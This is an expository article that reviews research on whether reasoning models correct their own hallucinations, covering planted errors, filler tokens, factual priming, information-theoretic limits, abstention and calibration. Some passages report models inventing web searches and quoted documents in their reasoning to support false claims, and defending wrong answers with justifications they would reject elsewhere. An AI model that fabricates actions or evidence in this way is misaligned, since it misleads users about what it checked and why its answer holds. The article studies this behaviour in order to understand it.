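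In one case, the researchers planted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9 in the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model responded "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem. Models expressed such doubts more often after most kinds of disturbance. When the researchers' paraphrase of a trace removed its expressions of doubt, the models continued in the more confident style and made more mistakes.

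But doubt did not reliably show that a model had found a false statement. The same model also wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, before concluding that the step was right. Adding "Wait" after a false statement raised the recovery rate on logic problems by only about one percentage point, partly because these models already recovered often without it.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports much less favourable results. When the researchers inserted complete wrong solutions into the models' reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but the models still did far worse than when they solved the problems from scratch. The models were also worse at judging whether such a solution was correct than at solving the problem themselves.

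The choice of models does not explain this disagreement, because both studies included distilled R1 models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. But the errors were very different. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step in a trace that had led the same model to a right answer, and they used only problems that all the models had solved. Yang and colleagues supplied an entire faulty argument, written by a weaker model and ending in a wrong answer. One bad step is easier to reject when the rest of the trace is sound. Hallucinations also tend to occur on questions that a model cannot answer reliably, which von Recum and colleagues had excluded.

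### The model's own errors

Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves. The models had left these errors uncorrected, so he presented them as the user's and counted how many the models then corrected. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of 76 factual errors, and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8% of 130. Llama-3.1-8B had recovered from 65% of the planted GSM8K errors under the same conditions.

Llama-3.1-8B corrected only 4.3% of its own mathematical errors from the same source, so the main contrast is between planted errors and natural ones rather than between facts and mathematics. The natural errors were a hard sample because the models had already missed them once. Both models are also small and were not trained to reason at length, so a current reasoning model might do much better.

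Macar and colleagues tested something closer to a reasoning model's natural errors. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They chose 40 traces in which the model gave that option without mentioning the hint, then copied openings of different lengths from each trace into a prompt without the hint. The model did not immediately abandon this reasoning. The longer the opening, the more often it chose the wrong option. The increase was usually gradual, so the reasoning could lead to a false answer without any single sentence being glaringly wrong.

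### False facts in a controlled domain

Models can react to false facts when they judge someone else's reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers when it saw the original reasoning. It accepted 39.2% when false facts came at the end and 18.4% when they came at the beginning. Across the models tested, adding more false facts did not consistently lower acceptance further.

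*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* examines how false facts develop in a model's own reasoning. The researchers took their questions from RFCs, numbered documents that define technical standards for the internet. A typical question is when a particular RFC came out or which earlier RFC it replaced. The correct answers can be found in the documents, but the researchers did not control what the model learned about these documents in training.

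DeepSeek-R1 answered each question five times. The researchers kept 439 questions on which its answers were consistent and at least four were wrong, and 500 on which all five were right. Traces that ended in wrong answers averaged 9.3 explicit reflections, compared with 4.4 in traces that ended in right answers, and contained more than twice as many phrases such as "but wait".

These averages are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that reflection amplifies false claims. Most of the wrong answers came from fixed questions about details such as dates, while the right answers came from open questions beginning with "why". Obscure details could cause both more hesitation and more errors. The most important false claims appeared 1.42 times each in the wrong traces, only slightly more than the 1.31 times in the right ones. Even in the wrong traces, the model corrected 42% of the false claims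 it had introduced and rejected another 13%.

Individual traces give better evidence that models reinforce their own false statements. In one, DeepSeek-R1 had to name the RFC that RFC 3866 replaced. It wrote that RFC 3866 was about email headers, when it is actually about language tags in directory services. The model then described a web search that never happened and quoted an invented document header that supported the mistake. Its final answer, that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing, was also false. The invented search resembles the check of a researcher's CV that gpt-oss-20b made up in its reasoning.

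The researchers also tested whether correcting the first false statement would repair the final answer. In 40 hallucinated traces, they inserted a correction before, at or after the first error and removed the text that followed. The model incorporated 71.8% of the edits, but only 22.5% of cases ended without a hallucination. Earlier corrections had more influence than later ones.

Several things could explain the low success rate. Sometimes the model accepted the correction but made other false claims, and sometimes it rejected the correction and invented something new. The paper also argues that the model favoured claims that fitted the question and had no knowledge of its own to support the correction. The design made success harder too, because a distilled model with 14 billion parameters continued traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and an answer counted as hallucinated if even one factual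 error remained. Still, the researchers supplied the correct information, which a model would have to find by itself in true self-correction. A model that notices its first error may therefore still give a hallucinated answer.

### When one false statement leads to another

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), published before reasoning models became common, showed that a model could defend a wrong answer with claims it would reject if asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and airline routes. The models usually gave their answer in the first word and then justified it. GPT-4 denied that 9677 was prime and claimed that it equalled 13 × 745. In a separate conversation, it recognised that 13 was not a factor of 9677.

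ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications in this way, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. This is good evidence that models can recognise some of their own false statements, but the figures may overstate this ability. On the questions about primes, every proposed factor was wrong, so a model that habitually answered "No" would have scored perfectly.

Asking the models to think step by step removed all errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate on the prime number questions to at most 10%. The models no longer had to choose an answer before working it out, so the improvement does not require self-correction. In 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, it made false claims that it could reject when asked about them separately.

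Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their first answer. That may explain why a false opening sentence had so little effect on later claims in GPT-4o's biographies, since the rest of a biography doesn't have to justify a wrong date of birth the way a model has to back up a claim that 9677 is not prime by giving factors.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat hallucination as a state that builds up over a reasoning trace. They distinguish between a step that introduces a false or unsupported statement and reasoning that has come to depend on one. In traces from a distilled R1 model with 8 billion parameters, 13.7% of steps introduced such a statement, but the reasoning depended on one at 27.6% of steps. An error could therefore affect the trace well after it appeared.

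Lu and colleagues trained a detector to estimate this state from the model's internal activity. In the example traces, its score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct steps. The detector's training may explain part of this pattern, because it included an extra penalty for scores that were too low after a suspicious step but no matching penalty for scores that stayed too high. The researchers also removed traces whose labels seemed illogical, which may have excluded some sudden recoveries.

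### What a model can check a statement against

A model can check arithmetic by redoing it, and a claim about the question by rereading the question. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, the altered solution multiplied a worker's pay by 1.5 for overtime. Llama 3.3 70B cited the problem's figure of 1.2 and corrected the calculation. Reasoning models are good at finding these errors. Von Recum and colleagues report that o3 located the first mistake in 91% of faulty multi-step arithmetic solutions, compared with 44% for GPT-4.

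A model cannot check a remembered date by calculation. OpenAI describes how DeepSeek-V3, instructed to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question. Because the dates differ, at least two must be wrong, but the right date cannot be calculated from them.

In a closed-book question, the model can check a fact only against other information it recalls. This can expose an error. GPT-4 wrote that the senator John P. Hale had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when Zhang and colleagues asked about his education separately, it correctly named Bowdoin. The check works only if the model recalls the correct fact and favors it over the original error.

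### Five false statements that agree

If memories can be compared only with one another, a model may find that they agree even when all of them are wrong. Suppose a trace contains these statements:

1. Charlotte Brontë was born in 1820.
2. *Jane Eyre* came out in 1857.
3. She was 37 when it came out.
4. She died in 1861.
5. The novel came out four years before her death.

Every statement is false, even though the subtractions are correct and Brontë is alive when her novel appears. She was born in 1816, published the novel in 1847 at the age of 31, and died in 1855, more than seven years later. The wrong dates are also easy to confuse with true ones, because her sister Anne was born in 1820, *The Professor* came out in 1857, and her father died in 1861.

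A model could check these statements repeatedly in a longer trace without finding a problem. The third and fifth statements add no independent evidence, because they follow from the dates and would agree with them whether the dates were true or false. Even correct intervals would not show that the dates are true. If the model added ten years to each of the true dates, Brontë would still be 31 when the novel appeared, and the time from publication to her death would be unchanged.

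If the model then recalled that Brontë died in 1855, it might reject the true date because four other statements agree with the false one.

The RFC audit contains a real example of a model explaining away a conflict. Each question in its second set included three false claims. On 56% of these questions, at least four of DeepSeek-R1's five answers failed to correct all three. One question asked why certain network nodes must verify the UDP checksum, a simple error check, to prevent someone from forging an HMAC, a cryptographic code that reveals tampering. The model produced the objection "But wait, HMAC itself is supposed to provide authentication," but then invented ways in which the HMAC might depend on the checksum and accepted the false premise.

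Agreement is better evidence when two memories arise independently. Suppose again that a model recalls 1847 with probability 0.6 and 1857 with probability 0.4. If two independent recalls give the same date, the probability that it is correct rises to

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.69.$$

If the second recall just repeats the first, the two always agree and the probability remains 0.60. Statements in a trace fall between these cases, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. The more a later statement depends on an earlier one, the less evidence their agreement provides that either is true.

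## Better recall and extra computation as other explanations

Thinking could reduce wrong answers even if a model never corrected a mistake, because a longer trace gives the model more computation before it answers, and because related facts in the trace may make the right fact easier to recall.

### How extra tokens could help

A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. If it answers a question directly, it can compute only at the positions of the question and the answer. Each additional token adds a position where the model can compute something, and it can use the result at later positions through attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier parts of the text. This can happen even if the token means nothing to a reader.

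The content of a meaningful trace can also help. Related facts can make the model more likely to give the right answer, as with the date of *Jane Eyre*, even if they don't contradict anything.

Researchers can separate these effects with a filler trace, a meaningless thinking trace of a chosen length. If a model answers more accurately after filler, the content of its reasoning cannot be the cause. Neither can self-correction, because the filler contains no false statement to correct.

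### Which models benefit from filler

Early tests found no benefit from filler text. In their 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei, Wang and colleagues had models write dots in place of intermediate steps, and accuracy did not improve. Lanham and colleagues found the same in 2023 when they tried filler text on commercial models. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly.

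That paper also showed that, on certain tasks, models trained to use filler did as well with it as with a real chain of thought. In 2024, another group improved a model's scores on several benchmarks by including special pause tokens throughout its training, but the results were mixed when the group added them only at the end.

More recent models can use filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition maths problems without reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a string of numbers came before the answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), many frontier models improved at arithmetic with filler, but GLM-5 showed no significant gain. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice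 questions, with smaller models tending to benefit more.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what models compute during the filler. They asked DeepSeek-V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Its accuracy was 54% without filler and about 72% with 100 to 500 filler tokens. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

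The researchers also decoded the model's internal values while it added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared just before the answer. To test whether the answer depended on these values, they took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the values at the filler positions from the first question to the second. The first question's answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's most likely outputs for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

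This is good evidence that models do useful computation during filler, but we may learn little from it about recalling a single fact. When DeepSeek-V3 got the two-fact sums wrong, Brauer and colleagues could still find both facts in its internal values, but not the sum.

### Repeating "Let me think."

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested filler on closed-book questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, three models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They took all 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which is built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

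They first sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, often by more when $k$ was large. It nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified.

A high pass@k does not always mean that a model knows the answer. A model that picks at random from 100 plausible years on each attempt has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of picking the right one at least once in 100 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem on EntityQuestions by choosing kinds of questions with many possible answers, such as the names of authors and spouses. They also reported accuracy with a single answer, which lucky guesses inflate much less.

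The filler test replaced each trace from Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. The model then answered with this text as its trace. The table shows its accuracy with one answer per question.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler trace | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Real trace | 27.9% | 56.9% |

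The gain from filler was roughly three-quarters as large as the gain from real thinking on SimpleQA Verified, and more than four-fifths as large on EntityQuestions. These shares are approximate because the averages for real thinking leave out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second. Still, most of the improvement in single answers appeared without any reasoning that the model could have checked or corrected.

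The model might simply work better in thinking mode, perhaps because its developers trained it more in that mode. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues gave it a trace containing "Let me think" only once. The model did consistently better with the full-length filler, so the extra length mattered. In one example, the question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model was wrong both with thinking off, when it answered 2019, and with the single phrase. It gave the right year, 2018, with the long filler and with its real trace. The real trace did little more than restate the question and plan a web search that the model could not run.

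On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved performance until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, but performance then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. Gekhman and colleagues measured performance as a weighted average of the gains in pass@k, with more weight on large values of $k$, so single-answer accuracy may have peaked at a different length. The decline also doesn't prove that extra computation becomes harmful, because the longest filler repeats "Let me think." about 4,000 times (at roughly four tokens per phrase), and text that strange might confuse a model for other reasons.

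The study reports right answers but does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. This matters because, in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted many more SimpleQA questions with thinking on and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Filler might also have led it to attempt more questions. The filler experiment therefore shows that accuracy can rise without self-correction, but not that hallucination falls.

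### Writing down related facts

Filler never fully matched real thinking in pass@k, so the content of the traces also seems to matter. Gekhman and colleagues found few step-by-step derivations in the traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly listed candidate answers, planned searches and recalled facts related to the question. The researchers suggest that recalling these facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking of one concept can bring related ones to mind for people, and they call this factual priming.

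To test it, they had another model extract the facts from each trace. They removed facts that only restated the question and any statement that linked the question to the correct answer. They also removed statements that linked the question to the answer Gemini 2.5 Flash had given, so that the list would not reveal its choice. Gemini then answered again with the remaining facts, either as extra context with thinking off or in place of its trace with thinking on. Because the list also adds length, each version had a control that used meaningless text of the same length.

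The facts helped considerably more than the meaningless text, whether thinking was on or off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list of facts gave the same pass@k as full thinking and used far less text. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the correct answer in any context, performance fell but stayed considerably better than with meaningless text, so the benefit did not depend on the answer getting past the filter.

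When asked for the tenth King of Nepal with thinking off, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed all ten kings in its trace and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from that trace, except the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It again answered Birendra. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

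The model did not need to correct anything here. It had no reasoning trace in which to write a wrong king and replace him, and the list already contained the first nine. But the example is unusually favourable, because the tenth king naturally follows a numbered list of nine, and most questions in these tests have no sequence to complete.

The comparison doesn't rule out self-correction. The facts came from traces in which the model may already have corrected mistakes, so the list could include corrected facts. But if thinking helped mainly by letting the model check a draft answer, a list without any draft answer should not have worked so well.

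### When the related facts are false

Recalling related facts can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues generated 100 traces per question and used a model with web search to check each fact. They called a trace clean if all its facts were true and hallucinated if at least one was false. They excluded traces with no facts or with facts that the checker could not confirm or refute. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

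Hard questions could explain much of this gap, because a model that knows little about a subject will probably get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared hallucinated and clean traces for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the share of right answers in hallucinated traces against the share in clean ones and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the line passed through zero, a slope of 0.84 would mean that a question answered correctly in 50% of clean traces was answered correctly in about 42% of hallucinated ones.

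Chance alone can produce a slope below 1, which weakens it as evidence. If false facts had no effect and the questions' true success rates were spread evenly from zero to 100%, random variation in the measured rates would still flatten the slope to about 0.83 with ten clean traces per question, or about 0.96 with 50. Most questions may have had far more than ten clean traces, but the slope alone does not show how large the real effect is.

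Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem in another analysis. They calculated the accuracy they would get on each question by choosing only certain traces, then averaged over the questions. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy was 30.2% when they chose traces that contained facts and 31.3% when all the facts also had to be true. On EntityQuestions, the same requirement raised accuracy from 58.4% to 59.8%. False facts are therefore associated with wrong answers even within the same question, but the difference is much smaller than the raw percentages suggest. False facts may not cause all of this difference, since a trace that starts badly could produce both a false fact and a wrong answer.

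This risk could grow as the trace gets longer. If each fact independently had a 10% chance of being false, a trace with five facts would be free of errors 59% of the time, but a trace with 20 facts only 12% of the time. The model would then need to correct more errors to keep its accuracy the same.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

Better recall can help only if the model has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, 13 models and eight answers to each question. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact. For example, a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money stops just before the name of the band's bassist, Bobby Paterson.

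A fact counts as stored if the model gives it in more than half of its gradable answers, either by completing the passage or by answering a question after it. Thinking is off in this test, so the model has little chance to work out the answer from other facts.

The standard for recall is stricter. The model gets four differently worded questions without the passage, two asking for the bassist and two asking for the band he helped to form. It must answer all four correctly more than half the time. Some facts meet this standard with thinking off, and others only with thinking on.

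The table shows results for five models. The last two columns, calculated from the published shares, give the percentage of facts that the model could not recall directly but could recall with thinking.

| Model | Stored | Stored and recalled directly | Stored facts recovered by thinking | Unstored facts recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 64% | 17% |
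| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 50% | 13% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 21% | 2% |

The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, compared with less than 20% of unstored ones. It was especially useful for obscure facts. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for those from the most visited.

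Part of the large gap between stored and unstored facts may come from the scoring. A model that has stored a fact may already answer three of the four questions correctly and need to improve on only one, while a model without the fact may have to improve on all four. The recovery rates also leave out facts that a model knew with thinking off and lost with thinking on. The strongest models also have few unstored facts. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40, so GPT-5 mini, with more than 350, gives a more reliable comparison.

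The researchers considered whether thinking merely makes a model's answers more varied. That would make the model more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but not to be right nearly every time. Models trained to think improved on both measures, so variety cannot be the main explanation for their improvement. It may be the main explanation for the Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to think and did so step by step only when prompted. They more often got at least one answer right but became less consistent. GPT-4.1, also prompted to think, improved modestly on both measures.

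*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that thinking mainly helps models recall stored facts. The evidence fits both this explanation and self-correction. A model that first wrote the wrong bassist and then replaced him with Paterson would also need to have stored the fact, and its answers would also become more consistent. The filler experiment better separates the two explanations because it removes the text in which a correction could occur.

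One result gives self-correction some support. Models had more trouble with questions that reversed the order in the Wikipedia passage, such as asking for the band instead of the bassist. But when they could choose from four options, most did at least as well on the reversed questions as on the others, so they could recognise some answers that they could not produce. A model might therefore recognise the right name and drop a wrong one, but only if it first recalled the right name somewhere in a long trace.

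### Training models to recall

If thinking helps mainly with recall, training a model to recall better should reduce its errors even if it learns nothing about checking its work. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* tests this with gpt-oss-20b. The model answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly with an empty reasoning trace and 60.1% with its usual reasoning. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised its TriviaQA accuracy to 61.2% but did not improve its mathematics, which suggests that the model had not yet learned to reason about facts as well as it could.

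The researchers then used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. The model wrote a trace and an answer, and the reward depended on the answer and its format, not on the content of the trace. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after training. The middle column shows the results when the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its own traces that had led to correct answers.

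| Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

Reinforcement learning worked best on TriviaQA, and the gain on SimpleQA was too small to be statistically significant. The TriviaQA traces grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107. Their reasoning did not look consistently better, but the right answer often appeared earlier.

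For example, one question asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*. Before training, the model considered Rabindranath Tagore, then settled on an invented author, Abdul Hamid, and repeated the name several times. After training, the whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." The trained model gave the right author immediately, so the improvement did not come from correcting an error within the trace.

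In other traces, the trained model still switches between answers. When asked where the Manuel M. Torres Dam is, it suggested Mexico, then considered Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico, which is correct. The model had the right country from the start, so it didn't correct an error, although the trace might look like successful self-correction.

Because the reward gave no credit for abstaining, training may also have encouraged the model to guess. The study does not report abstentions, so the gains in accuracy may overstate any fall in hallucination.

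Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained models to write down useful facts. The model received a question and up to ten related facts, none of which contained the answer. It had to add facts that linked them. A separate model, which the researchers did not train, then answered from the combined list, and the first model earned a reward if the answer was right. More than half of the added facts were ones that direct prompting had failed to bring out.

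This training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 36.2% to 42.3%. A second stage, in which the model learned to answer by reasoning without writing the list, raised it to 44.9%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning with reasoning. The advantage was smaller on TriviaQA, where questions need only one fact (62.3% against 61.2%). Because these models always had some related facts in the prompt, the results do not show how well they would find a starting point on their own.

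### A limit on what thinking can add

If a model has stored nothing about a fact, it can only infer the fact from others or guess it, however long it thinks. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the experiments on 14 reasoning models, expressed this idea as a limit on accuracy.

Suppose a question has $m$ possible answers, all equally likely, and nothing else the model knows makes one more likely than another. An obscure person's birthday is close to this. Let $A$ be the correct answer, $M$ the trained model, $T$ everything the model writes in response to the question, and $R$ its final answer. The fact may have influenced $M$ during training. After that, it can affect the text only through the model:

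$$A \rightarrow M \rightarrow T \rightarrow R.$$

This is because the software draws each token using only the model and the earlier text. The correct answer has no further effect on which tokens are drawn, so $P(T \mid A, M) = P(T \mid M)$.

Mutual information, written $I(A;M)$, measures how much knowing $M$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. One bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely answers. The data-processing inequality states that no step in such a chain can add information about its starting point, so

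$$I(A;R) \le I(A;T) \le I(A;M).$$

Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. Let $P_e$ be the probability that $R$ is not the correct answer, and imagine telling someone who already knows $R$ what $A$ is. You first say whether $R$ is correct, which takes at most one bit. If it is not, you say which of the $m$ answers is, which takes at most $\log_2 m$ bits. The remaining uncertainty about $A$ is therefore

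$$H(A \mid R) \le 1 + P_e \log_2 m.$$

Because all $m$ answers were equally likely at the start, $H(A \mid R)$ also equals $\log_2 m - I(A;R)$. Combining the two expressions and replacing $I(A;R)$ with the larger $I(A;M)$ gives

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;M) + 1}{\log_2 m}.$$

With 1,000 possible answers, $\log_2 m$ is about 9.97. If the model has stored one bit about the answer, then

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{1+1}{9.97} \approx 0.80.$$

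However long the model reasons, it will fail to give the right answer at least about 80% of the time, and it could fail more often. For example, if the one bit only narrowed 1,000 answers to 500, a guess would be right 0.2% of the time. If the model instead stored one in ten of these facts completely and nothing about the rest, it would also have stored about one bit per fact on average, and it would be right about 10% of the time.

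Here $P_e$ includes abstentions. In this example the model can be right on at most about 20% of questions, so its hallucination rate must be at least its answer rate minus about 20 points. If it answers 90% of questions, it hallucinates on at least about 70% of all questions, but if it answers only 15%, the limit does not require any hallucination. The limit does not determine how many questions the model will attempt.

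The formula also can't be used to work out how much a model has stored. The limit depends on $I(A;M)$, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure. If the model had stored five bits, the minimum error would fall to about 40%, and if it had stored the whole answer, the formula would give no useful limit. The limit is also weaker when some answers are much more likely than others, because a model can then do well by guessing the most common one.

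The argument does not rule out self-correction either. A model that has stored the right date may first write a wrong one and then replace it. The limit applies only to the final answer, and it is the same whether the model recalled that answer immediately, corrected an earlier one, or drew several answers and combined them by vote.

### Why turning thinking on helps more than prolonging it

These results help explain why turning thinking on can greatly improve accuracy even when longer thinking adds little. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA roughly doubled with an average of fewer than 500 thinking tokens. The information limit is the same with and without thinking, so GPT-5 must have been well below it when answering directly, because it had stored many facts that it could not produce without thinking.

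Zhao and colleagues suggest that a modest amount of reasoning brings out most of the facts a model can recall, and that more reasoning cannot supply the facts it can't. Suppose a model recalls 40% of the answers directly, could recall another 20% with thinking, and cannot recall the other 40% at all. If every 250 tokens of thinking recover half of the recoverable answers that remain, accuracy rises to 50% after 250 tokens and 55% after 500. Another 3,500 tokens add only 5 more percentage points.

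This explanation can hold even if some of the other 40% are stored. With thinking on, GPT-5 still failed to recall about 12% of the Wikipedia facts, even though it had stored them. Accuracy can therefore stop rising well below the information limit because the model still can't recall some stored facts when it thinks. SimpleQA may include more facts that models have not stored, since its makers chose questions that earlier models got wrong. Without a measure of storage for those questions, it is hard to tell whether the plateau comes from missing facts or failed recall.

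The results for Qwen3 show the same difficulty. Thinking did not improve the accuracy of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models had not stored enough of the answers. Yet Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking nearly doubled pass@k for the larger Qwen3-32B. The larger model may have stored more facts, but the measures also differ. A correct answer that appears once in 100 attempts counts fully towards pass@100 but hardly affects single-answer accuracy.

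Hallucination can rise again even if accuracy levels off. In the example above, suppose the model attempts 40% of the questions it cannot get right with no thinking, a third of them after 500 tokens and 60% after 4,000. Its hallucination rate would be 24%, then 15%, then 24%, much like the figures for GPT-5. The rate falls at first because the model recalls more answers and attempts fewer of the questions it cannot get right. It rises later because the model attempts more questions that it still cannot get right.

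## Confidence and the decision not to answer

Longer thinking often changes whether a model answers. For Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA, more than 90% of the errors that disappeared with longer thinking became abstentions. Whether this resembles self-correction depends on why the model declined to answer.

### When "I don't know" replaces a wrong answer

Suppose a model wrongly says after a little thinking that *Jane Eyre* came out in 1857, and after more thinking says "I don't know". One can argue that this is a kind of self-correction, even though the model never gives the right date. The extra thinking may have revealed that the model lacked the fact, and "I don't know" is true if it cannot recall the date.

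Abstention here falls short of self-correction because no false belief became a true one. A model that had become more cautious about everything would also have declined this question, without detecting any problem with 1857. Abstention can still be evidence that a model detects its errors, provided that general caution does not explain it.

Researchers can test whether longer thinking helps a model detect its errors or only makes it decline more often by checking whether the new abstentions fall mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions after short thinking and gets 60 right. After longer thinking, it declines 20 of them and leaves its other answers unchanged. If it declined at random, about 8 of the 20 would be questions it had got wrong, because 40% of its original answers were wrong. The number would be higher, perhaps 18, if it detected its errors.

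| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short thinking | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Longer thinking, random caution | 48 | 32 | 20 | 40% |
| Longer thinking, errors detected | 58 | 22 | 20 | 27.5% |

The hallucination rate falls in both cases, but the error rate when answering falls only in the second.

A model that becomes more cautious will usually first drop the answers it was least sure of, and many of those will be wrong. The test therefore needs a control in which the model thinks briefly but is told to be more careful, so that it also declines about 20 questions. If 18 of the answers it drops were wrong too, longer thinking added only caution. If 13 were wrong, longer thinking made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

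Published totals allow a rough version of the test. When Zhao and colleagues turned thinking on in Qwen3-8B, it attempted about 59% fewer SimpleQA questions. If it had declined questions at random, its correct answers would also have fallen by about 59%, but they fell by only about 13%. The model either declined mostly questions it would have got wrong or recalled new answers that replaced some of those it lost.

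### Measuring confidence

A model can decline the right questions only if its confidence tracks its accuracy, a property called calibration. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ answers into bins by confidence, such as 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of right answers:

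$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 400 of a model's 1,000 answers fall in the top bin, with an average confidence of 95%, and 280 of them are right. The accuracy in that bin is 70%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.25. The bin holds 40% of the answers, so it adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 to the total.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 72% of questions right and always states 72% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. AUROC measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

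### Two studies of stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets. Each model answered the questions and rated its confidence in each answer on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure. The table shows three of the pairs on two closed-book question sets, TriviaQA and the harder NonambigQA.

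| Non-reasoning → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4-32B → GLM-Z1-32B | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B → EXAONE-Deep-32B | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 |

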